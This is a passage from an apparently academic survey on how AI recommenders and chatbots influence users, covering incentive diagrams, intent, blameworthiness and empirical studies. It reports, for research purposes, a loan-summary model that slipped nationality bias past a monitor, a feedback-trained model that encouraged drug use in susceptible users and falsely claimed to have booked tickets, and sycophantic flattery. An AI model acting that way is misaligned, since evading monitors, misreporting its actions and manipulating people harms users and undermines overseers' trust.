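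Lukes's view resembles an impact incentive with the added condition that the agent could have known about the effect. He also ignores what the agent was trying to do, and compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. The added condition is essential to explain why he does not think the early cigarette companies were exercising power. Every profitable policy open to them damaged their customers' lungs, so there was an impact incentive on their customers' health, but they could not have known about the damage.

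The resemblance is weaker in another respect. Suppose the panda system could also show the dull panda posts that charm nobody, which also get 1.38 under the new scoring. Not every optimal policy would then change opinions, so there would be no impact incentive, even if the system happened to show the charming posts and changed the opinions of 60% of its users.

For Lukes, this strengthens the case against the site's owner, because the owner could have avoided the effect without giving anything up. Applying his view therefore requires measuring the impact of the policy the agent actually followed. The impact incentive is more useful for predicting side effects before anyone builds a system, because it identifies the ones that no optimal policy avoids.

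Lukes would also apply his test to the owner, not the system. Learning that pandas change people's opinions would not improve the system's score, because the score doesn't depend on opinions. The owner has the click records, and an employee could probably spot the change in them in an afternoon. Wrong would count the change as an exercise of the owner's power only if somebody had noticed it.

### Blame and what the agent should have believed

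To add "could have known" to a mathematical definition, we need a way to represent what the agent knew. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer one possible way in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), alongside their definition of intent. Their degree of blameworthiness is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much more likely an action made a bad outcome than some alternative would have. The number is lowered if the alternative was burdensome.

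Let $P_a$ be the probability that the action a leads to the outcome, and let $c(a)$ be the cost of the action, such as effort or danger. The blameworthiness of a relative to an alternative b is

$$\max(0,\ P_a - P_b) \times \frac{N - \max(0,\ c(b) - c(a))}{N}$$

where N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the cost of the alternative excuses the agent. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative.

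Showing pandas rather than cats raises the probability of changing a user's opinion of pandas by 0.6. If that change is a bad outcome and the two feeds cost the same, the degree of blameworthiness for showing pandas is 0.6. If cat posts take extra staff time with a cost of 2, the degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.48 when N is 10, or to 0.3 when N is 4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. They include cost because people do not usually blame a man for failing to save somebody when the rescue would have killed him.

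This measure does not depend on intention. In the trolley problem, a man can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, if he pulls it, he is fully blameworthy for the one death, although he intended only to save the five. They treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention.

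The measure depends on whose probabilities one uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who believes that a medicine is harmless and gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. The doctor had received a warning about such patients but was too lazy to read it. He is hardly to blame by his own probabilities, but they think one should instead use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning.

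This gives a way to restate the disagreement about the careless drug company. Its managers thought the drug was safe, so by their own probabilities the company's degree of blameworthiness is close to zero, which fits Wrong's view that it exercised no power. By the probabilities they would have had after testing the drug, the degree is high, which fits Lukes's view. For the early cigarette companies, the degree is low even by the best-informed probabilities of the time.

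*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) says that responsibility usually requires both a causal condition and an epistemic condition, which concerns what the agent was aware of. It describes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness as very similar to an epistemic condition. But their definition doesn't settle what an agent should have known, because it lets the analyst use whichever probabilities seem most appropriate. Those are easy to choose for the doctor, who had the warning in his office, and much harder to choose for a company that would have had to commission years of research.

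Treating the research as one of the agent's options doesn't avoid this judgement. The second mining company would then have the option of paying for a groundwater survey and staying away if the wells were at risk. Under the formula, the company would be to blame for skipping a cheap survey but not a ruinously expensive one. However, a company that puts the risk to the wells at 1% will also think that a survey has at most a 1% chance of saving them. By its own probabilities, its degree of blameworthiness can't exceed 0.01, even if the survey is free. Getting a higher figure requires using somebody else's probabilities, such as a geologist's, and so deciding that the company should have shared them.

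Ethicists who discuss AI developers rely on a similar standard. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for its use in conflict because such uses are reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the developers wanted them. Developers may avoid that responsibility by taking steps to make these uses less likely. The paper does not define "reasonably foreseeable" precisely, on the grounds that its own case is clear. But the side effects of recommending videos are often less obvious than the military uses of a drone.

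Blameworthiness is also hard to assign when many agents produce an effect together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each has good reason to expect the others to overfish, his restraint would make almost no difference, so his degree of blameworthiness is low. The group, considered as a single agent, has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1, because together the fishermen could have saved the fish. The white families who moved to the American suburbs were in much the same position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide a group's blame among its members. Adding up the members' degrees of blameworthiness would not work, since these can total far less than 1.

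## Where the formal line between means and side effect breaks down

The tests for instrumental control incentives and for intent change one variable and hold everything else fixed. A system that learns from records of real people may be unable to change one variable by itself, because some things about people always change together.

### Variables that change together

Two critics of path-specific objectives illustrated the problem with a mobile game. A system picks each new player's first opponent and is scored on how much the player then spends. Suppose that a longsword costs $2 and a mace costs $10. The mace has much better lighting effects but is no more useful in a fight, and new players know this. If a stronger opponent beats a new player with the mace, the player attributes the loss to the mace, ranks it above the longsword and buys one. If the opponent uses a longsword, the player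 still ranks the two weapons equally and buys the cheaper one. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the player's ranking.

The designers don't want the system to mislead players, so they score it on what each player would spend if his ranking had not changed. This removes the incentive to mislead if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword instead of a mace. Both opponents then teach the player how to use a sword and differ only in their effect on his ranking. With his original ranking, he would buy the longsword whichever opponent he met. The system gets $2 either way, so it gains nothing by misleading him, but it might still do so because the choices are tied.

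The mace is a harder case because players learn to use whichever weapon they see. A player who loses to a mace then overrates maces and also knows how to use one.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | What the player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Weapons equal | $2 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | $10 |
| Mace, with the ranking reset | Mace | Weapons equal | No records |

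The new score depends on the last row, and no player in the records fits that row. The system could have learned that players buy the mace when they rank it higher, in which case it predicts $2 and has no reason to prefer the mace. But it could equally have learned that players buy the mace when they know how to use it. Resetting the ranking then doesn't change its prediction, so it still predicts $10 and matches new players with the mace as before.

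The system could also mix the two rules, attributing a share w of the extra $8 to skill and the rest to ranking. Every value of w from 0 to 1 fits the records perfectly. With the ranking reset, the system predicts that a player who met the mace will spend 2 + 8w dollars, which is more than $2 unless w is 0. Ridge regression, a common statistical method that penalises large weights, would split the $8 about equally between skill and ranking and predict about $6. The designers would have weakened the incentive without changing what the system does.

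The system isn't necessarily making a mistake. Perhaps players buy whatever they know how to use, in which case their skill is the means and their inflated opinion of the mace is a side effect. But the records don't rule out that only the ranking matters, and that the system picks the mace because earlier players came to overrate it.

More data may not help much. A million players may include an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger but buys the mace because it looks nice. She fits the last row, so the system's treatment of everybody else could depend on her taste. The designers could reset skill as well as ranking, but opponents affect players in many other ways, and any of these effects that correlates with ranking can take the place of skill. If the designers reset all of them, the system would have no basis for choosing one opponent over another, and picking opponents at random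 would be simpler.

Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Their term at the time, "control incentive", could suggest that an agent without one leaves the variable alone. Everitt and colleagues agreed with the critics that such an agent may still influence the variable as a side effect. In their 2021 paper, they changed the term to "instrumental control incentive" because the concept covers only control that is a tool for getting utility.

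The new name prevents a misunderstanding but doesn't solve the problem in the game. The supermarket's effect on village conversation was unrelated to its profits, whereas the matching system picks the same opponent that a system trying to mislead players would pick. Carey accepts that path-specific objectives work only if the variable is robust to unintentional influence, and leaves open when that is true.

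### One system, two diagrams

The verdict can also depend on which part of a system one calls the agent. A Q-learner learns a score for each action in each situation, equal to the expected reward, and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the panda recommender is a Q-learner and users click on the first panda post with probability 0.4. After training, its table of scores has 0.97 for cats and 2.0 for pandas, so it shows pandas.

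One way to draw this is to treat the whole system as an agent whose utility is clicks, which gives the original diagram and an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. Another is to say that the agent is only the step that reads the table and picks the highest number. Its utility is that number, which was in the table before the user arrived and doesn't depend on what she comes to think. In this diagram no arrow leads from her opinion to the utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive and the change in her opinion is a side effect.

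Carey, who credits the example to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, points out that the physical system is the same in both diagrams. Its influence may still be "finely-tuned" to the objective. The table's value for pandas is 2.0 only because pandas changed the minds of earlier users. In this way the table is like a click model trained on old records of the panda feed.

A similar problem arises when engineers train two parts together, as in an actor-critic system, where the actor chooses actions and the critic scores them. They train the actor to choose actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic to match its scores to the actual reward. The two parts resemble a sales assistant who recites whichever pitch his manager rates highest and a manager who only wants her ratings to be accurate. If a frightening pitch sells the most, she will rate it highest and he will recite it. Together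 they behave like someone who needs the customers to be frightened, although neither of them does.

*Discovering Agents* proposes identifying the agents in a system by experiment. Researchers change how some part of the world works, let the system learn about the change, and see which parts behave differently when everything else stays fixed. If pandas stopped charming people, the critic would have to change its scores to keep them accurate, but the actor would carry on as before if the scores stayed the same. The experiment therefore identifies the actor and critic as two agents with different aims. The test for an instrumental control incentive is for a single agent, so it doesn't apply to the pair.

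According to the paper, the arrows are also reliable only when nothing except the agent's own decisions adapts to changes elsewhere. The second diagram of the Q-learner doesn't meet this condition, because if users reacted differently to pandas, training would put different numbers in the table, which would change the agent's utility.

One can also leave the critic out of the diagram and treat the actor and critic as one agent that maximises reward. This restores the instrumental control incentive, but *Discovering Agents* didn't prove that the simplification was legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that, for a system that makes a single decision, this one agent is a faithful summary of the actor and critic. A summary is faithful if changing the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as making the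 matching change in the summary.

Jørgensen and colleagues also treat countries as agents. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They then altered the citizens' preferences and predicted the results as if each country had preferences of its own. When each country followed its median voter, the predictions had 89% less error than a guess that nothing would change, but when a randomly chosen citizen decided, they had 9% more. This suggests that whether it makes sense to attribute an aim to an organisation depends partly on how the organisation makes decisions. The method wouldn't settle whether the supermarket chain foresaw what its analyst had written in a memo, because it uses only behaviour.

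The proof also doesn't make the more detailed diagram wrong. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one can't say whether something is an agent without first making arbitrary choices, such as where its boundary lies and which causal variables to use. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of one's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

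The objection has some force, but people who disagree about where the agent is can still agree about what would happen in an experiment. If pandas stopped charming users and the engineers retrained the Q-learner, it would switch to cats. This is good evidence that its choice of pandas depends on changing opinions, whichever diagram we use. A company that says its system has no incentive to change opinions could have chosen the diagram in which the incentive disappears, so it would be risky to accept that assurance without asking how the company drew the diagram.

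### Influence that nobody planned

The instrumental control incentive describes agents that follow an optimal policy, which training doesn't necessarily produce. Training keeps whatever behaviour scored well, and this behaviour can depend on influencing people even if nothing in the system represents the influence. For example, the Q-learner's table stores a value for showing pandas but doesn't represent what users think of pandas.

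*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares three kinds of deception. A stick insect deceives birds just by how it looks. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and would play differently if she expected something else. Only the poker player clearly intends to deceive, although the stick insect may be the most successful.

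The panda system looks more like the opossum than the poker player, but Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such a system can still have intentions. They discuss systems that learn by trial and error, without a model of how the world works, and then look up what to do. People also do many things on purpose without planning them, such as locking the front door while thinking about lunch. Ashton and Franklin use a definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff that doesn't mention planning. Under it, someone intends a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

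This argument is reasonable for clicks, which the designers reward and the table predicts, but it works much less well for opinions. Even if a high score for pandas counts as a belief that pandas will get clicks, it is hard to find anything in the table that could count as a belief that they will change anyone's mind. So by Duff's definition, the system might intend to get the clicks, but it would not intend to change the opinions that produce most of them. Ward and colleagues' definition of intent has a similar difficulty because it relies on the agent's own model of the world.

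Ashton and Franklin have a practical reason for wanting to find intent in software. Competition law often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business. If a supermarket chain leaves its prices to an algorithm, and the algorithm learns to sell below cost until a competing butcher closes, a court that refuses to look for intent in algorithms may be unable to apply the law. Asking what a reasonable company would have done is a test for negligence, and some offences require intent.

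Language models are harder to judge than a table of scores because they have learned a great deal about people and could represent their influence on a user. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which read the summaries and made the decisions. The training data favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they think finding out would take further investigation.

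They suggest investigating such cases by changing what the model believes and seeing whether it acts differently. They compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably repeating something that worked before, without considering what the owner believes. With the loan model, one could tell the model that the monitor is switched off and see whether the summaries start to mention nationality.

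The results would still need careful interpretation. Smith and colleagues give examples in which a prompt meant only to tempt a model to lie seems to change what it believes. A model in an invented scenario may also be role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that there may sometimes be no fact that settles the matter. Reading a model's written reasoning can help. In 2025 they considered this a sound way to label examples but doubted that it would always be enough.

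*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention in AI, and that a well-known textbook calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

If the trained system has no intention to change opinions, one might attribute the intention to the process that trained it. *Discovering Agents* applies similar reasoning to a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by the paper's definition. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a trained system that no longer learns generally isn't an agent, while the process that trained it is.

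It is more accurate to say that training selected for the change in opinion than that it intended to make people love pandas, just as it would be strange to say that evolution intended to deceive birds. Selection still matters to the users. Suppose they get tired of pandas and start skipping them. A system that no longer learns will keep showing pandas, but one that the site retrains every week will move on to whatever now gets the most clicks, which could be otters if people are just as easily charmed by those. The predatory supermarket chain was dangerous to the butcher for a similar reason, because it would respond if he found a way to stay open.

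The developers are the only candidates who clearly have plans. At first, they may want clicks and not think about opinions at all. If they then learn from the records that panda posts get clicks because users grow fond of pandas, and commission more panda posts for that reason, changing people's opinions has become one of their means, even though the software still doesn't represent opinions. If they never look at the records, the change in opinions remains a side effect.

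## Evidence on how AI systems come to change people's choices

The developers of the panda system could learn from their records that it changed people's opinions. With most real systems, finding out why they influence people takes an experiment. Researchers can test whether training rewards the influence by varying the training and seeing whether the system starts to influence people more. They can also tell a system how to behave and measure how much its users change, but this reveals little about whether a system would learn to behave that way by itself.

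Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trained a simulated news recommender in different ways, scoring it on how accurately it predicted readers' clicks. Showing readers an article on a topic always made them more interested in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often, so the recommender changed its readership under any kind of training. With ordinary training it learned from one click at a time, and the changes were a by-product. The researchers then added population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learn in parallel and copies of the most accurate regularly replace the least accurate. A recommender that had made its readers more predictable was now less likely to be replaced. Accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%,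 those from population-based training had also changed their readers more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. The researchers call an incentive "hidden" when a system behaves as though it were absent, and they warn that a change in the training method can reveal it. Both kinds of recommender had the same score to maximise and the same readers, so engineers could not have told from a diagram of the task which one would exploit its influence.

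### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies can score replies by whether users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on this kind of feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. They then trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst, and repeated the cycle.

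Some of the simulated users treated the model as a therapist and told it they wanted to go back to drugs or violence. Others wanted it to book a ticket, but the booking tool produced an error that they couldn't see. A third group was considering trying something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time, and a fourth asked political questions that revealed their own views. At first the model behaved well, apart from some poor advice to the undecided. After a few cycles it was encouraging the drug users, claiming to have booked tickets, leaving out the risks of smoking and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

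Whether the influence in these cases was a means or a side effect depends on what went into the score. The undecided users asked for advice, acted on it and then rated the rest of the conversation. The researchers had made those who took the harmful option enjoy it, so persuading users to smoke was a means to better ratings. The customers' false belief that they had a ticket was also a means, because they gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. But each therapy conversation ended after a single reply, which the user rated straight away, so nothing he might do afterwards could affect the score. Pleasing him raised the rating, and any relapse would have been a side effect.

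Few real people would approve of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users welcoming such encouragement and the rest preferring sound advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by what users revealed about themselves. It encouraged the susceptible users to take drugs and treated the others properly. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a company relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem. Training on approval also made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model.

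The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about its intentions, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its reply.

No people took part in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so it measured a tendency to manipulate rather than a change in people. The researchers also wrote the simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour. They admit that the undecided users, who rate the chatbot more highly because they are so pleased with the harmful choice, are unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training produces this kind of influence when users reward it, but it can't establish how often real users would.

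Training seems to reward AI systems for flattering users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its chatbot with about 500 million weekly users. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

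In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a flattering model, so from the company's point of view the flattery was a side effect. But if users gave flattering replies better ratings, as OpenAI believes they sometimes did, then flattery was a means to a higher score. The effect on users' anger or impulsive decisions is a separate matter, because the model could get a thumbs-up for encouraging someone to resign whether or not he then resigned. OpenAI's longer account does not measure that effect.

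Steven Lukes would ask whether OpenAI could have found out that the model flattered users. Unlike the supermarket directors, who never read the memo, OpenAI did receive a warning, because some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. It released the update anyway because it had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Those users' approval was a poor way to detect the problem, which was that the model did too much to please them. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and within days of withdrawing the update OpenAI was adding a test for it. By Lukes's standard, the flattery and at least some of its effects on users were clearly foreseeable.

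### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much chatbots flatter people and how that flattery affects them. They first gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models approved of the person's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

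The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined a dispute in which the forum had ruled against them, and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the other, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the flattering replies.

| Experiment | People | Rated themselves more "in the right" by | Were less willing to make amends by |
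|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% | 10% |

Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to these results. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

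These percentages probably overstate the effect of flattery, because they compare it with something close to its opposite. According to the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o in the live conversations to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the 25% difference may therefore come from people who doubted themselves because a chatbot criticised them. A neutral version would have helped separate the two effects.

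The researchers chose how GPT-4o would behave, so the experiments measure a change in people. The survey of 11 models is evidence that they tend to flatter, but not of where that tendency came from. The experiments suggest why training might encourage it. According to the preprint, people in the live conversations rated the flattering version's replies 9% higher for quality and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

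It is harder to tell whether their changed view of the quarrel was part of the reason. A man might rate a reply highly because it convinced him that he was right, in which case changing his mind is a means to a good rating. Or he might just enjoy the compliment, and his refusal to apologise to his sister would be a side effect. To tell which, we would need to know how he would have rated the same reply if his view of the quarrel had not changed, as with the users who see pandas without coming to love them. Nobody can observe that directly, but a rough substitute would be to look at people who were already certain that they were right. If they rate flattering replies as highly as everybody else does, changing people's minds probably adds little to the ratings.

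Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer and longer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no AI to talk to or discussed personal matters every other day with one of three chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their views, but all three had the same instructions about tone and style.

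Both groups were more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent as much time with others as before, and the researchers found no significant effect on their intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. But they felt that people understood them only 0.13 points better than the AI did, compared with 0.56 points for users of the neutral chatbot.

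These effects are small. The change in willingness to ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, so there is little sign that it would have kept growing. The satisfaction result is more tentative, because the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure before the trial. But a fifth of a point would matter if it lasted and applied to everybody who uses a flattering chatbot.

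The researchers again decided how the AI would behave, so the trial measures a change in people. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because they thought it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to offer flattery even if it never trains on ratings.

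It is less clear that such a company would gain if users enjoyed their friends less. If disappointed users then spent more time with the chatbot, their disappointment would be a means to more use. The trial couldn't test this properly because the researchers had fixed the schedule of conversations. It showed only that the flattered users did not withdraw from other people during those three weeks.

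*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports another trial, in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different chatbot conditions for four weeks. They found no significant difference between the conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people also have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

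### Borrowed opinions and hidden objectives

People can also pick up opinions from a machine without asking for its advice. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how people write with an assistant whose text suggestions favour particular opinions. The writers began to judge and develop the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for ideas. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants changed both the opinions people expressed and those they held afterwards.

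Experiments that give an assistant an opinion can show that writers adopt it, but not whether an assistant would ever acquire an opinion because spreading it was useful. Everyday writing tools more plausibly influence people as a by-product. *Reactive Writers* mentions research in which suggestion systems biased towards positive language affected the mood of what people wrote. Suppose a phone keyboard suggests "great" because people often type it. Its users may come to sound more cheerful, although nothing in the keyboard's training depended on their mood. This could change if engineers scored the keyboard in training by how often people accept its suggestions. Users who had picked up the phrases it often suggested would accept more of them, so the training would reward the influence.

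At the other extreme, researchers have told an AI to manipulate people. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that named the manipulative tactics in the model's replies and explained the hidden incentive the replies might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface.

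In this experiment, the researchers made influence a means to an end, so the result is not evidence that systems acquire such aims in training. It does suggest that the model's success depended heavily on people not knowing what it was doing. The same kind of warning might be less useful when the influence is a side effect. If a keyboard has no hidden objective, there is none to expose, and a user who is told only that it tends to be cheerful may see no reason to resist.

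### Conversations outside the laboratory

In laboratory studies, researchers usually choose the topic, the chatbot or both. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examines ordinary use, based on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and summarise them in groups.

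Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that he has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't true to his own values, or acts against those values. An AI disempowers him if it moves him in any of these directions. This definition covers side effects, because it doesn't depend on anybody's aims. It also excludes many changes in behaviour. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation has lost a skill but can still go where she wants.

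It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential to disempower. They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. In some of the conversations they found, Claude emphatically confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. A moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

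The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

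However, the study had no comparison group. A man who thinks his family is plotting against him might have believed it just as firmly without talking to Claude. The rates therefore describe what happens in conversations, not a tendency to manipulate or how much Claude changed anyone. In most of the worrying cases, users had asked for the verdict, script or reassurance they got. Claude mainly went along with them and rarely invented falsehoods.

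To test whether training rewards this behaviour, the researchers examined conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. When they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, they gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. Training directly on these ratings might therefore discourage influence that people notice and regret, but encourage influence that they never notice. This is uncertain, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

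The other test used a preference model, which predicts how good people would find a reply. Developers use these predictions as a reward in training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strictly barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This is the closest the study comes to measuring a learned tendency to manipulate. Training with this reward would do little to teach or remove the behaviour, so disempowering replies look more like a by-product than a tactic. However, artificial prompts are an imperfect guide to real conversations, and a system trained directly on raw ratings might behave worse.

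Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe potential to disempower grew between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers could not identify its cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. It is also possible that the models made fewer plain mistakes, so fewer users rated conversations to report them, and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample.

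### Gradual disempowerment

Most of these studies follow one person and one chatbot. People could also lose influence over society as a whole, and the usual categories of risk allow for this happening without a manipulator. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists manipulation under malicious uses, but lists risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, along with AI's effects on jobs.

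Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence even if no AI system ever tried to take it. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, competition leads improving AI systems to take over more of the work that people do, including making culture, because they do it better or more cheaply. As people become less central to the economy and other institutions, they are less able to keep those institutions in line with human values. They also have fewer positions of influence from which to change the process.

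Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. It has good reasons to listen to workers, because it needs them healthy and educated and a general strike would cripple it. Over thirty years, companies replace most of their staff with AI systems, and the government comes to rely on taxes from a few dozen very profitable firms. It can now neglect everybody else and still fund itself. Each company was only cutting costs, just as each villager who drove to the supermarket was only buying groceries. None of the companies wanted to weaken the voters, and none of their AI systems gained anything by it.

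Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people will have to compete with other people who use AI assistants before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If a speechwriter with an assistant produces ten speeches in the time a colleague needs for one, the colleague will get an assistant or lose the job. If the speeches then reflect the assistant's values more than the speechwriter's, political language will change even though a human still approves every word.

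The tests for incentives and formal intent require a single agent, so they are not much help when thousands of firms each make a decision that has almost no effect alone, as with fishermen who overfish. Clarissa Hayward would include the combined effect in a study of power, as she does with the housing market. Dennis Wrong would not call it an exercise of power unless somebody had foreseen it.

There are several reasons to doubt this outcome. People who lose their jobs can still vote. Pensioners do very little paid work, yet many governments are very careful not to upset them. If voters saw their influence slipping, they could tax the firms, regulate them or demand a share in them, and use AI systems to work out how. This is a serious objection, but pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and many of those people are their children. It is hard to know whether a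 vote would be worth as much in a state that needed nobody's work, because there has never been one. A country that slowed its companies down might also lose business to countries that didn't.

People can also hand over a task without giving up control. Someone who lets an AI system fill in her tax return still decides whether to use it next year. People may want to delegate much more than they do now, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings in their study could reflect a lasting desire to defer. The important question is whether people can take a task back. That is easy with a tax return, but it would be very difficult for a country that had stopped training doctors twenty years ago.

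The evidence for the argument is still thin. Experiments on flattery last for weeks and find small changes in individuals, and the conversations with Claude suggest that severe cases are rare. These results don't count for much against the argument either, because a society could lose control of its institutions without any of its members having a strange conversation with a chatbot. Because the argument is a forecast about institutions, testing it would need different data, such as whether governments become less responsive to workers in places where machines have replaced them.

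Lukes could object, as he did over Hurricane Katrina, that saying nobody controls the process would suit the people who do control parts of it, such as directors who decide whether to replace their staff and ministers who decide what to tax. If Kulveit and colleagues turn out to be right, their warning will make it harder for these people to call the loss of influence unforeseeable, just as the first evidence against smoking made it harder for cigarette companies to say that about the harm from cigarettes.

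## Design methods that remove the incentive or limit the effect

A company that knows its AI system may change people can alter how it scores the system before release. Researchers have developed two main ways to do this. A path-specific objective removes any gain in score from influencing people, although the system may still influence them as a side effect. An impact penalty lowers the score when the system influences people, which discourages side effects too but gives it an incentive to control what people think.

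### Scoring a system as if it had no influence

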